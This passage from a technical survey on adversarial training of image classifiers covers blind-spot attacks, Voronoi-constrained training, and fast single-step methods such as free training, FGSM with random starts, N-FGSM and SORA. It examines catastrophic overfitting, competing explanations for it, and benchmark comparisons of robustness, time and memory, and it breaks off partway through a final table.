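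### Do attacks succeed more often far from the training set?

If coverage matters, new pictures that resemble the training pictures should be harder to attack than unusual ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019). They used the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues had released, and their own network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For each test picture, they computed the average distance to the five most similar training pictures, using a network's internal features because raw pixel distances are a poor measure of resemblance. They then attacked every test picture that the network classified correctly.

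On all three datasets, the attack's success rate tended to rise with a test picture's distance from the training set, whether distance was measured with features from an ordinary network or a robust one. The overall rate was 6.4% on Fashion-MNIST, 9.7% on MNIST and 37.9% on CIFAR-10, where the test pictures were also furthest from the training set. This fits the covering argument, but it is only a correlation. A blurred or oddly posed frog may be far from the other frogs and also close to the boundary with another class, in which case the attack might still succeed even with more training pictures nearby.

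Zhang and colleagues next looked for "blind spots", natural inputs that the network classifies correctly but that are easy to attack. They slightly reduced the contrast of the MNIST digits and sometimes also lightened them. Clean accuracy stayed at about 98%, but the attack succeeded far more often, even when they shrank its radius in proportion to the contrast. They took this as a sign that adversarial training protects only inputs near the training data.

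A simpler explanation fits the numbers better: black pixels can end up outside the range seen in training. During training, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a black pixel never rose above 0.3. Lowering the contrast turns black into dark grey, and an attack can then push the pixel past that limit. For eight of the thirteen results, the table gives the highest value a black pixel can reach after both changes.

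| Contrast | Lightening | Attack radius | Highest value of a black pixel after the attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.70% |
| 90% | 0 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.20% |
| 80% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.30% |
| 90% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.20% |
| 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45% |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.50% |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.45% |
| 70% | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

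The success rate rises with the highest pixel value in every row, and the other five results fit the same order. Distance from the training set explains much less, since Zhang and colleagues found that it hardly changed when the digits were altered. The digit experiment therefore mostly tests an attacker who goes beyond the assumed perturbation set by combining a brightness change with pixel noise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack falls outside the set used in training. The CIFAR-10 correlation is better evidence for gaps in coverage.

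### What networks do outside the balls

Trained networks behave much better outside their training balls than the covering theorems assume, since the theorems allow a learner to do anything there. Almost no CIFAR-10 test picture lies inside a training ball, because two different photographs practically never agree to within 8 steps on all 3,072 values. A learner that was reliable only inside the balls could therefore get nearly all the test pictures wrong, yet the best models on RobustBench withstand AutoAttack on more than 70% of them.

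Robustness still generalizes from training to test images less well than ordinary accuracy does. Schmidt and colleagues used PGD to train a CIFAR-10 network that classified almost all its training images correctly, even under attack. On test images, it reached about 87% clean accuracy but only 47% robust accuracy, some 50 points below its robust accuracy on the training set.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested their theory on artificial data designed to expose the problem. The two classes are flat squares of side 20, two units apart, in a space whose dimension can be varied. The 450 training points form a grid on which balls of radius 1 only just cover the squares. Each test point is at the centre of a grid cell, exactly one unit from the nearest training points, so a perturbation perpendicular to the square moves it outside every ball. Networks trained with PGD became easier to attack as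 the dimension of the space grew, while a nearest-neighbour classifier made no mistakes at any attack size. Denser grids of 1,682 and 6,498 points made the networks more robust, but they remained less robust than nearest neighbour with 450 points.

These results go in the direction the theory predicts, but the effect is smaller than the theory suggests. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019), reports accuracy averaged over attack sizes from zero to the largest tested. It fell only from 94% in codimension 10 to 87% in codimension 500, where by Theorem 5 the training balls fill less than 1% of the tube. The attacks were FGSM and a basic multi-step method, and stronger ones might lower both figures. Even so, a network with only 100 hidden units was mostly right in a region where the theorems give no guarantee.

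Nearest neighbour is also less attractive on real data than in the theorems. On MNIST, it kept 78% accuracy under attacks that reduced the adversarially trained network to 0%, but those attacks were aimed at the network. An attack that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell designed for nearest neighbour fooled it but not the network.

The 2019 paper proposes keeping the network and changing the region the attacker may search during training. It replaces the ball around each training example with the example's Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to that example than to any other. These cells fill the whole space. They are large where the classes are far apart and small where the classes are close, so the defender no longer has to choose a radius. In practice, the attack takes gradient steps from a training example and stops before a step that would bring it closer to an example of another class than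 to its starting point. To save time, it checks only the ten nearest examples in each of the other classes.

On the artificial squares, training with Voronoi cells raised average accuracy from 94% to 99% in codimension 10 and from 87% to 92% in codimension 500. On MNIST, the new network matched that of Mądry and colleagues up to a radius of 0.3 and was far more accurate at 0.4, with 76.3% against 2.6%. The comparison at 0.4 favors the new network, however, because the older one had been trained for a radius of 0.3. Retraining with ordinary balls of radius 0.4 raised average accuracy from 67% to 76%, compared with 81% for Voronoi cells.

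On CIFAR-10, the more telling case, the two methods tied at an average accuracy of 29%. The Voronoi network did better against large changes and worse on clean pictures. If uncovered space between the training balls were the main reason for poor robustness on photographs, letting the attacker use all of that space should have helped more. A weakness of the comparison is that every point in a Voronoi cell takes the label of the training picture nearest in pixel distance, which is an unreliable guide to what a photograph shows.

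### How much of the input space does a class occupy?

Salvatore and colleagues studied the whole input space instead of the surroundings of the training images. For each class, they examined the region of all possible images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this region by starting with random noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence passed that threshold. They then estimated how many dimensions the samples spread across, mainly with the participation ratio, which counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially.

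| Images | Dimensions in use | Dimensions available |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | 3,072 |
| One class region, ordinary CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 | 3,072 |
| One class region, most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | about 20 | 150,528 |
| One class region, ordinary ImageNet network | over 130,000 | 150,528 |

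An ordinary network's "cat" region thus extends in almost every direction, and most of the images in it look like static. Any picture of a dog is then likely to be very close to some "cat" images, which would explain why small changes can fool the network. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, has the same problem. Its region for a string of random letters is as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

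Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension of the class regions fell as robust accuracy rose, and random images lay further from those regions. The fall in dimension is the most direct evidence that adversarial training affects a network outside the perturbation balls used in training. Training included no random noise, yet the networks' outputs on noise changed across the whole input space. The class regions of the most robust networks still have more than ten times the dimension of natural classes. For a few of these networks' most compact classes, including horse, dog and deer, images produced from pure noise began to look like the animal.

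Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires class regions with about as few dimensions as natural images have. Their data show a correlation, but two features of the method may exaggerate it. First, when a region lies close to every starting point, the search stops almost at once, and the sample is still nearly pure noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions. The measured dimension is therefore high partly because the distance is short. Second, the 90% confidence threshold excludes most real photographs from the region measured for robust networks, which are typically 60–70% confident on the photographs they classify correctly. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident on real test pictures.

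## How do faster methods cut the cost, and why do some of them collapse?

Nearly all the extra computation in adversarial training goes into the attack steps. Faster methods get the gradients for those steps from passes that training needs anyway, use fewer steps, or reduce the computation per step. The simplest method takes a single FGSM step per update. It works well at first, but in some runs the network loses almost all its robustness within a fraction of an epoch, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting.

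### One backward pass for both the picture and the weights

An ordinary weight update already does most of the attack's work. Extending its backward pass through the first layer also gives the gradient with respect to the pixels. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, built a training method on this:

1. Add the current perturbation to a batch of pictures, then run one forward and one backward pass.
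2. Update the network with the weight gradients.
3. Move the perturbation by the full radius in the direction of the pixel gradients' signs, and clip it to the radius.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on the same batch until it has had m rounds.
5. Go on to the next batch, starting from the perturbation left over from the last one.

Every picture goes through m attack steps, and each step also updates the network's weights. Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of updates the same as in ordinary training. But each attack step uses gradients from weights that the method has just replaced. The network also trains on the same pictures m times in a row, which lowers clean accuracy when m is large.

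On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 8/255, the free method with m = 8 replays took 785 minutes to train a wide network, compared with 780 minutes for ordinary training. Seven-step PGD training took 5,418 minutes, nearly four days on a Titan X GPU. The free method reached 46.8% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack and 86.0% clean accuracy, compared with 45.8% and 87.3% for PGD training. With m = 2, its robust accuracy was only 33.9%. On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues trained a network to 40% accuracy under PGD attacks in about two days on four P100 GPUs. Earlier teams had used 53 and 128 GPUs for adversarial training on ImageNet.

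### Attack steps in the first layer only

The pixels affect the rest of a network only through the output of its first layer. Once an attack has the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, it can get pixel gradients from the first layer alone. Dinghuai Zhang and colleagues used this in a method called You Only Propagate Once (YOPO), also from 2019:

1. Run a full forward and backward pass, and store the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output.
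2. Hold the stored gradient fixed and pass it back through the first layer to get a gradient for the pixels. Take a small step and project the picture back into the perturbation set. Do this n times.
3. Run another full pass to refresh the stored gradient, and continue until there have been m full passes.

YOPO-5-3 makes five full passes with three small steps after each, so a picture gets 15 steps for little more computation than five full passes. The stored gradient becomes less accurate as the picture changes, because the later layers would respond differently to the new picture. The full passes correct for this.

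YOPO-5-3 reached 47.98% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack. Shafahi and colleagues got 48.03% from their method with the same network design and batch size, so the two ways of saving passes produced about equally robust models.

### A single step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to FGSM, which researchers had given up on for training. They suspected that the free method worked mainly because its attack did not start from the clean picture. Their version has four steps:

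1. Add noise to every pixel value, drawn evenly from the range −ε to ε.
2. Compute the pixel gradients there and move every value by 1.25 ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Clip the total change to the radius.
4. Update the weights on the result.

This method takes two pairs of forward and backward passes per update, compared with eight for seven-step PGD. It trained an 18-layer network to 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 8/255, in six minutes on one RTX 2080 Ti GPU. The original code of Mądry and colleagues took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware.

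Wong and colleagues got most of that speed-up from a smaller network, half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and falls once over a short run, rather than from the single step. With the same changes, PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes and the free method in 17.4. The single step therefore made training about 2.8 times faster, and the other changes made it about 280 times faster.

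The 45% target also favours the weaker single-step method, because PGD training can exceed it by more. In longer runs with the same aids, PGD training reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while the single-step method reached 46.1% in 12 minutes.

On ImageNet, at a radius of 2/255, the single-step method took 12 hours on four of the same GPUs and reached 43.4% robust accuracy. The free method took 52 hours to reach 43.3% but had higher clean accuracy, at 64.4% versus 60.9%.

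Wong and colleagues also checked that the robustness was real by using an exact solver, which can prove for small MNIST networks that no allowed change causes an error. At a radius of 0.1, the solver proved this for 96.8% of test digits on the network trained with the single-step method and 96.7% on the one trained with PGD.

### What a collapse looks like

The single-step method turned out to depend heavily on small details. Wong and colleagues got these results at a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

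| Starting point | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

In both failures, practically every pixel value changes by exactly 8/255, the limit. FGSM takes a step of that size from the clean picture. A step of 16/255 from a random start has the same result after clipping, because it moves even a value that starts at one limit to the other. With a step of 10/255, about 37% of the values stop short of the limit. Wong and colleagues concluded that the training examples have to be spread through the whole perturbation set.

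Their recommended settings do not prevent collapse in every network. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) applied them to four network designs on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD was 47% on the design that Wong and colleagues had used, but 0.06% on a wide network. A closely related 18-layer network averaged 16%, with a standard deviation of 22 points, which suggests that about one run in three kept its robustness.

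This collapse is hard to detect from the usual training logs. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a network with plain FGSM, which starts each attack from the clean image, and saved the network every 100 batches. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The network still resisted the FGSM attack used in training.

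Even a short multi-step attack can fail to reveal the collapse. When Pan tested the collapsing network with three-step PGD, its measured accuracy rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD was defeating it. A defender who monitors training with a short attack could therefore mistake a collapse for an improvement.

### Why a fixed step leaves gaps

Training against FGSM can undermine the linearity the attack relies on, because the network can lower its training loss by curving the loss surface.

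Take a yes-or-no classifier like the one in the first section, and suppose that its loss along the FGSM direction is

loss = 0.5 + 0.3t − 0.04t²

where t is the size of the step in units of 1/255. A loss above 0.69 means a wrong answer. The clean picture has a loss of 0.5, so the classifier gets it right. At the training step of t = 8, the loss is 0.34, which is also right and even more confident. But every step from 1/255 to 6/255 produces a wrong answer, and the loss peaks at 1.06 when t is 3.75. PGD can find that peak with its smaller steps. The training loss contains only the value at t = 8, so it does not penalise the peak.

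Teymourian and colleagues measured this pattern in an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network that had collapsed during plain FGSM training. The table compares its accuracy under attacks of five sizes with that of a network trained with ten-step PGD.

| Attack radius | Collapsed network, FGSM | Collapsed network, PGD | PGD-trained network, FGSM | PGD-trained network, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 70.87% | 70.50% |
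| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.14% | 63.10% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 50.86% | 45.94% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.66% | 30.32% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 31.47% | 16.96% |

An FGSM attack of 3/255 fools the collapsed network much more often than one of 5/255. The larger perturbation set contains every change in the smaller one, so a network that resisted the whole larger set would do at least as well on the smaller one. This network has learned to resist particular step sizes and almost none between them. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting and found that with a larger training radius, FGSM accuracy peaks at a larger attack size.

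On this account, random starts help because they vary the points on which the network trains. Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead argue that random noise followed by clipping makes the average change smaller, and that smaller changes are less likely to cause a collapse. Teymourian and colleagues object that this cannot explain why N-FGSM works, since it uses more noise and doesn't clip the total change to the radius.

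### Measuring the bend at almost no cost

If the loss around a picture is linear, the pixel gradient is the same before and after the attack step. Teymourian and colleagues turned this into a measure called PertAlign:

PertAlign = cos(∇L(x′), ∇L(x′ + δ))

Here x′ is the picture after the random start and δ is the FGSM step. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a small step of size α in direction v, they derive

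1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) × ‖h⊥‖²

where h is Hv/‖g‖, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, g is the first gradient, and h⊥ is the part of h at right angles to g. A drop in PertAlign therefore indicates curvature that turns the gradient in a new direction.

The measure adds almost no computation because training already does nearly all of the work. The attack computes the first gradient to choose its direction. The weight update runs a backward pass on the altered picture, and extending this pass through the first layer gives the second gradient, as in free training. In one plain FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Pan saw a longer warning with a measure that takes more computation, the cosine between the training attack's direction and that of a PGD attack. It fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over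 the 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped.

SORA, the training method of Teymourian and colleagues, uses the same pair of gradients to choose the size of the step. If the loss along the attack direction is a quadratic curve, the best step is

α* = α / (1 − r)

where r is the slope at the end of a trial step α divided by the slope at its start. In the example above, the slope is 0.3 at the start and −0.34 at t = 8, so r is −1.13 and α* is 8/2.13, or 3.75. That is exactly where the loss peaks.

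In practice, SORA replaces the α in the numerator with a constant, caps α* at twice the radius, and averages r over earlier batches to avoid an extra pass. It then gives each colour value its own random step between 0 and α*.

The adaptive rule helps more on some datasets than on others. On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at the cap almost throughout, so SORA behaved much like FGSM with randomly varied steps. The rule mattered more on PathMNIST, a harder dataset of small colorectal tissue images, where SORA kept adjusting the step. Removing the rule and keeping only the random variation cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random variation instead lowered it only to 45.4%.

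### What the repairs change and what they cost

The table compares several repairs by passes per update and memory, using counts from Teymourian and colleagues. It leaves out differences in the amount of work per pass.

| Method | Main change | Forward passes | Backward passes | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | Noise up to ε | 2 | 2 | Normal |
| N-FGSM | Noise up to 2ε, no clipping to the radius | 2 | 2 | Normal |
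| SORA | Step size follows the curvature | 2 | 2 | Normal |
| GradAlign | Penalty when nearby gradients differ | 3 | 2 | About 3 times |
| ELLE | Penalty when the loss bends between random points | 3 | 2 | 3 times |
| MultiGrad | Moves only the values on which three random starts agree | 2, on three copies of the batch | 2 | 3 times |
| Two-step PGD | A second attack step | 3 | 3 | Normal |

GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, trains the network to reduce the bend directly. It compares the pixel gradient at the clean picture with the gradient at a randomly shifted copy, and adds a penalty to the training loss when they point in different directions. Reducing the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, which makes each update slower and takes more memory. PertAlign adds almost no time or memory because SORA only measures it and never trains the network to improve it.

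In Teymourian and colleagues' 18-layer CIFAR-10 results, GradAlign kept 82.4% clean accuracy and SORA 79.9%. These results do not support their argument that the GradAlign penalty constrains the network too much and lowers clean accuracy. GradAlign has a more serious problem at larger radii. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained with it at 16/255 in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, all three runs collapsed.

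N-FGSM, from de Jorge and colleagues, needs no penalty. It starts from noise of up to twice the radius, takes a step of one radius, and limits the result only to valid pixel values. At the usual radius of 8/255, a value can therefore move by up to 24/255 during training, well outside the set that the attacker may use. SORA's largest possible change is the same. The two methods also perform similarly on CIFAR-10, as the results of Teymourian and colleagues at four training radii show:

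| Training radius | N-FGSM, clean | N-FGSM, ten-step PGD | SORA, clean | SORA, ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.40% | 66.44% | 87.85% | 66.86% |
| 8/255 | 79.05% | 48.73% | 79.90% | 48.64% |
| 12/255 | 69.36% | 37.54% | 72.18% | 37.32% |
| 16/255 | 61.20% | 29.23% | 67.66% | 27.12% |

Neither SORA nor N-FGSM collapsed. SORA was more accurate on clean images at the larger radii, and N-FGSM was slightly more robust from 8/255 upwards. MultiGrad held 36.7% at 12/255 but fell to zero at 16/255.

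On PathMNIST, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM reached only 1.9%. The comparison favours SORA, because Teymourian and colleagues chose two of its settings on PathMNIST but ran the other methods with their published settings. Halving N-FGSM's step raised its accuracy under ten-step PGD on PathMNIST from 18.8% to 37.1%, but lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%. ELLE, with its published setting, came within a percentage point of SORA under AutoAttack but took about twice as long to train.

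A faster method can lose its speed advantage if it needs new settings for each dataset. In Pan and Yao's timings, ten-step PGD training took about 3.5 times as long as FGSM training, so four FGSM trial runs would take longer than one PGD run.

An attack computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can contain information about that label, and a network can learn to rely on that information instead of the image. LIET tries to remove this information during training. Recent explanations differ on whether such information causes the collapse.

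### Four explanations of the collapse

Teymourian and colleagues attribute the collapse to curvature in the loss surface between the clean image and the training example. PertAlign falls before robustness does, and on PathMNIST, choosing the step based on the curvature prevented a large loss of robustness. These results are good evidence that curvature plays a part in the collapse, but they don't explain why training fails to recover afterwards.

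**Weight drift.** Pan examined the network's weights to explain the collapse. Many training programs keep a running average of the weights alongside the current ones, and in the plain FGSM run, the averaged network kept 44–46% robust accuracy throughout the collapse. Pan took 12 pairs of averaged and current weights from around that time, mixed each pair in different proportions, and recomputed the training attack for every mixture. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level for all the mixtures, but after the collapse, moving from the averaged to the current weights removed 69–77% of the robustness. The gradient of the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back toward the average.

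This suggests repairing the model by replacing its current weights with their average whenever robust accuracy on held-out pictures drops. Pan built this reset into a single-step method with two additional loss terms. The reset reduced the share of CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed from half to none, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack reached 50.45%. The method needs three forward passes per update, and a run takes about half as much computation as multi-step training.

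The reset does not fix plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too. This weakens the case for the explanation, since Pan measured the flat training loss in plain FGSM runs but showed the repair working in a different method. The measured effect also appears only after recalculating the statistics that the network uses to rescale its internal values.

**Backdoor-like triggers.** In a backdoor attack, someone plants a pattern in the training data that the network learns to use for classification. Zhao and colleagues propose that FGSM creates such patterns by accident, because its perturbations for each class share a recognisable component. To test this, they penalised perturbations that resemble the average for their class. At a radius of 16/255, an 18-layer network trained with FGSM from a random start ended with 0% accuracy against ten-step PGD, and the penalty raised this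 to 34.0%.

However, the penalty also makes the perturbations more varied, which should prevent collapse under the curvature explanation too. Another of their measurements fits the trigger idea poorly, because the main patterns of the perturbations overlapped completely between classes after the collapse. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is only a weak component of the perturbation.

They also tried two fixes from work on backdoors. One epoch of training on clean images restored a collapsed network, but it tended to collapse again. Penalizing weights far from the average size in their layer had a more lasting effect. With the penalty, all three runs at 16/255 stayed stable and ended with 36.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD.

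**Lost cross-class features.** Some features help identify several classes, as wheels do for both cars and trucks. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) measured how much a network relies on these shared features. For each class, the researchers recorded how much each internal feature contributes to that class's score on attacked pictures. They then compared these contributions for every pair of classes and added up the positive similarities.

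In standard adversarial training at 8/255, the total was 25.6 when the network was most robust and 9.0 at the end of training. In a single-step run, it fell to 2.1 after the collapse. Wei and colleagues conclude that forgetting shared features is one mechanism of the collapse, but they did not test whether preserving those features would keep the network robust. They measured the features on attacked images, which the collapsed network misclassifies, so the low total could equally be a result of the collapse.

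These explanations can all be true at once because they concern different things: the loss around an image, the movement of the weights, the information in the perturbation and the features the network uses. Curvature has the best support as a direct cause, since it changes early and correcting for it helps. Weight drift is a plausible reason the damage persists. The evidence for triggers is harder to separate from the benefit of varied perturbations, and the evidence for lost features is only correlational.

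### Most of these methods assume ℓ∞ attacks

Both the free method and FGSM with a random start assume an ℓ∞ limit, as *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) points out. Their noise, sign steps and clipping treat each colour value separately. An ℓ2 attack has to divide a shared limit among all the values, so a defender cannot adapt the same procedure by changing only the radius.

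Teymourian and colleagues describe some of the repairs as also working only for ℓ∞ attacks, namely MultiGrad and the related ZeroGrad, which leaves values with small gradients unchanged. They adapted SORA to ℓ2 by drawing Gaussian noise, scaling it to the radius and using the gradient itself instead of its sign. With a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network trained this way reached 81.9% clean accuracy and 53.7% under ten-step PGD. They did not train a PGD network in the same ℓ2 set-up, so it is unclear how much robustness single-step training loses.

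## How much robustness do the faster methods give up?

On small networks and well-known photo datasets, the best single-step methods lose about half a percentage point of robust accuracy compared with well-run PGD training and take about 40% as long. On one set of medical images, the best single-step method for each network lost between 7 and 18 points.

### The same network and schedule for every method

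Results for fast methods are hard to compare across papers because the networks, schedules and data differ. Pan and Yao reimplemented 19 fast methods and two versions of PGD training in one codebase. With each method, they trained an 18-layer network for 100 epochs with three random seeds, using only the original training pictures. The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training pictures of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes.

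Pan's follow-up paper gives the radius as 8/255 in both training and testing. Pan and Yao do not state how many steps their PGD training takes. That training took 3.5 times as long as FGSM training, which fits seven steps (3.4 times the arithmetic of FGSM) better than the usual ten (4.6 times).

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for both versions of PGD and ten of the fast methods, with the standard deviation across seeds after each AutoAttack score. FGSM-RS is FGSM with a random start, and FGSM-RS-CS adds a technique that smooths convergence. NuAT penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed images, and FGSM-PGI starts each attack from information saved earlier in training.

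| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Time (seconds) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 | 1.39 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 | 1.90 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 | 1.40 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 49.89% ± 0.08 | 2,647 | 2.54 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 48.64% ± 0.38 | 1,824 | 1.95 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 5,612 | 2.01 |
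| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 | 1.39 |
| Free method | 75.20% | 44.34% ± 0.17 | 1,979 | 1.40 |
| PGD, plain | 85.35% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 | 1.30 |
| FGSM-RS | 77.66% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 | 1.39 |
| Plain FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 1,996 | 1.39 |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 32.46% ± 25.27 | 2,943 | 2.50 |

Pan and Yao developed LIET with two colleagues, so they have a stake in the ranking. But they publish their code and settings, so other teams can check it.

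### Which PGD result is the fair baseline?

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 fast methods score higher than plain PGD under AutoAttack, and NuAT beats it by almost six points, but none of the 19 beats PGD with averaged weights.

Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to every method, but they list PGD both with and without it. Plain PGD used 1.30 GB of memory on CIFAR-10, while every other method used at least 1.39 GB. The gap is nearly the same size on the other two datasets. Since extra attack steps don't need extra memory, plain PGD was probably the only method that kept no averaged copy of the network.

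If so, the fast methods' results include a gain from averaging that plain PGD lacks. Averaging raised PGD's robust accuracy by 6.2 points and lengthened training by only 1%, so PGD with averaging is the fair baseline. In separate CIFAR-10 tests, Teymourian and colleagues also found no robustness advantage for single-step methods. When they trained an 18-layer network with each method, ten-step PGD reached 46.15% under AutoAttack and the best single-step method, NuAT, reached 45.90%.

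The choice of test attack can also reverse a ranking. Under 50-step PGD, LIET leads averaged PGD by 1.8 points, but under AutoAttack it trails by 0.5. Another fast method, SSAT, falls from 51.5% under 50-step PGD to 38.3% under AutoAttack.

### Harder datasets

Some of the methods that do well on CIFAR-10 lose more on the benchmark's other datasets, either in robustness or in clean accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, time (seconds) |
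|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 57.62% | 26.90% | 48.07% | 19.77% | 28,573 |
| LIET | 50.47% | 26.64% | 44.80% | 19.88% | 11,463 |
| FGSM-PGI | 56.61% | 26.29% | 47.89% | 19.55% | 11,200 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 54.79% | 26.20% | 43.63% | 18.74% | 10,000 |
| N-FGSM | 53.22% | 24.86% | 47.50% | 18.79% | 8,163 |
| GradAlign | 54.61% | 25.37% | 45.43% | 17.87% | 35,944 |
| NuAT | 52.63% | 14.41% | 26.63% | 10.20% | 15,309 |

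On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET is about as robust as averaged PGD and takes 40% of the time. Its lead of 0.11 points is smaller than the variation between seeds. LIET gives up some clean accuracy for its robustness, scoring 3.3 points below averaged PGD on Tiny-ImageNet and 7.2 points below on CIFAR-100.

NuAT drops from second place on CIFAR-10 to the bottom of this table. Pan attributes this to the strength of NuAT's penalty, which works on ten classes but ruins training on 100 or 200. Pan's method uses a weaker version of the same penalty and adds a second penalty. It reached 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, both above averaged PGD.

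The Tiny-ImageNet result is the more convincing of the two. On CIFAR-100, Pan chose the penalty weights after comparing the AutoAttack scores of at least 11 settings, while the PGD result came from the benchmark's standard settings. The 0.25-point lead could easily come from that search.

### Where the savings disappear

GradAlign's penalty slows each update so much that training on Tiny-ImageNet took 26% longer than with PGD, and the resulting network was 1.9 points less robust than the averaged PGD network.

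Other methods save time but need far more memory. FGSM-PGI comes close to averaged PGD on every accuracy figure in the table above, but on Tiny-ImageNet it used 18.6 GB, about four times as much. FGSM-MEP-CS used 21.2 GB. ATAS, which adapts the step size to each picture, stores information about the whole training set, and Teymourian and colleagues could not fit it on an RTX 4090 GPU for Tiny-ImageNet. Storing such information would be difficult on full-sized ImageNet, where even one four-byte number for each colour value of each training picture would take nearly 800 GB.

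Searching for good settings can use up the time a faster method saves and still fail. On PathMNIST, the tissue images from the previous section, Teymourian and colleagues tried five settings each for GradAlign and ZeroGrad. Their best accuracies under ten-step PGD were 8.7% and 16.4%, both worse than the 18.6% that a network gets by giving every picture the same answer. ELLE did better, but its best setting on PathMNIST lowered its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.4 points.

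### Averages that hide failed runs

ELLE's AutoAttack score of 32.46% is an average over three runs and probably isn't close to the score of any of them. If two of the runs scored alike, the standard deviation of 25.27 points implies that those two reached about 47% and the third about 3%. By the same calculation, the third run scored about 47% under ten-step PGD and 37% under 50-step PGD. Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint that does best under ten-step PGD on held-out images, and in the third run ten-step PGD apparently failed to reveal an almost complete loss of robustness.

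Pan saw the same problem in a collapsed run of the later method. The selected checkpoint had 43.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD on the held-out images but only 7.5% under AutoAttack.

Checkpoint selection can also make an unstable method look stable. When Pan retrained plain FGSM, all three runs collapsed around epoch 20, but the benchmark lists the method at 37.28%, with a deviation of just 0.30. Averaged weights can survive a collapse, so checkpoint selection can still yield a usable network. Pan counted 11 collapses in the benchmark's CIFAR-10 training records, and the averaged network survived to the end of training in seven of them. On CIFAR-100, the averaged network eventually collapsed in all nine cases that Pan could recover.

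A benchmark score like this one reasonably measures what a careful defender could salvage from a run, but it doesn't show that the method is stable. Three runs are too few to show that anyway. Pan calculates that even four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%, and the same calculation gives 63% for three runs.

### Other datasets, networks and attack sizes

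Teymourian and colleagues tested SORA, their adaptive-step method, more widely and with fixed settings. The table compares 18-layer networks trained with SORA and with PGD, both tested under AutoAttack. For TissueMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of kidney cells, the perturbation radius is 3/255 instead of 8/255.

| Dataset | Ten-step PGD | Two-step PGD | SORA | N-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
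| CIFAR-10 | 46.15% | 42.30% | 43.83% | 43.95% |
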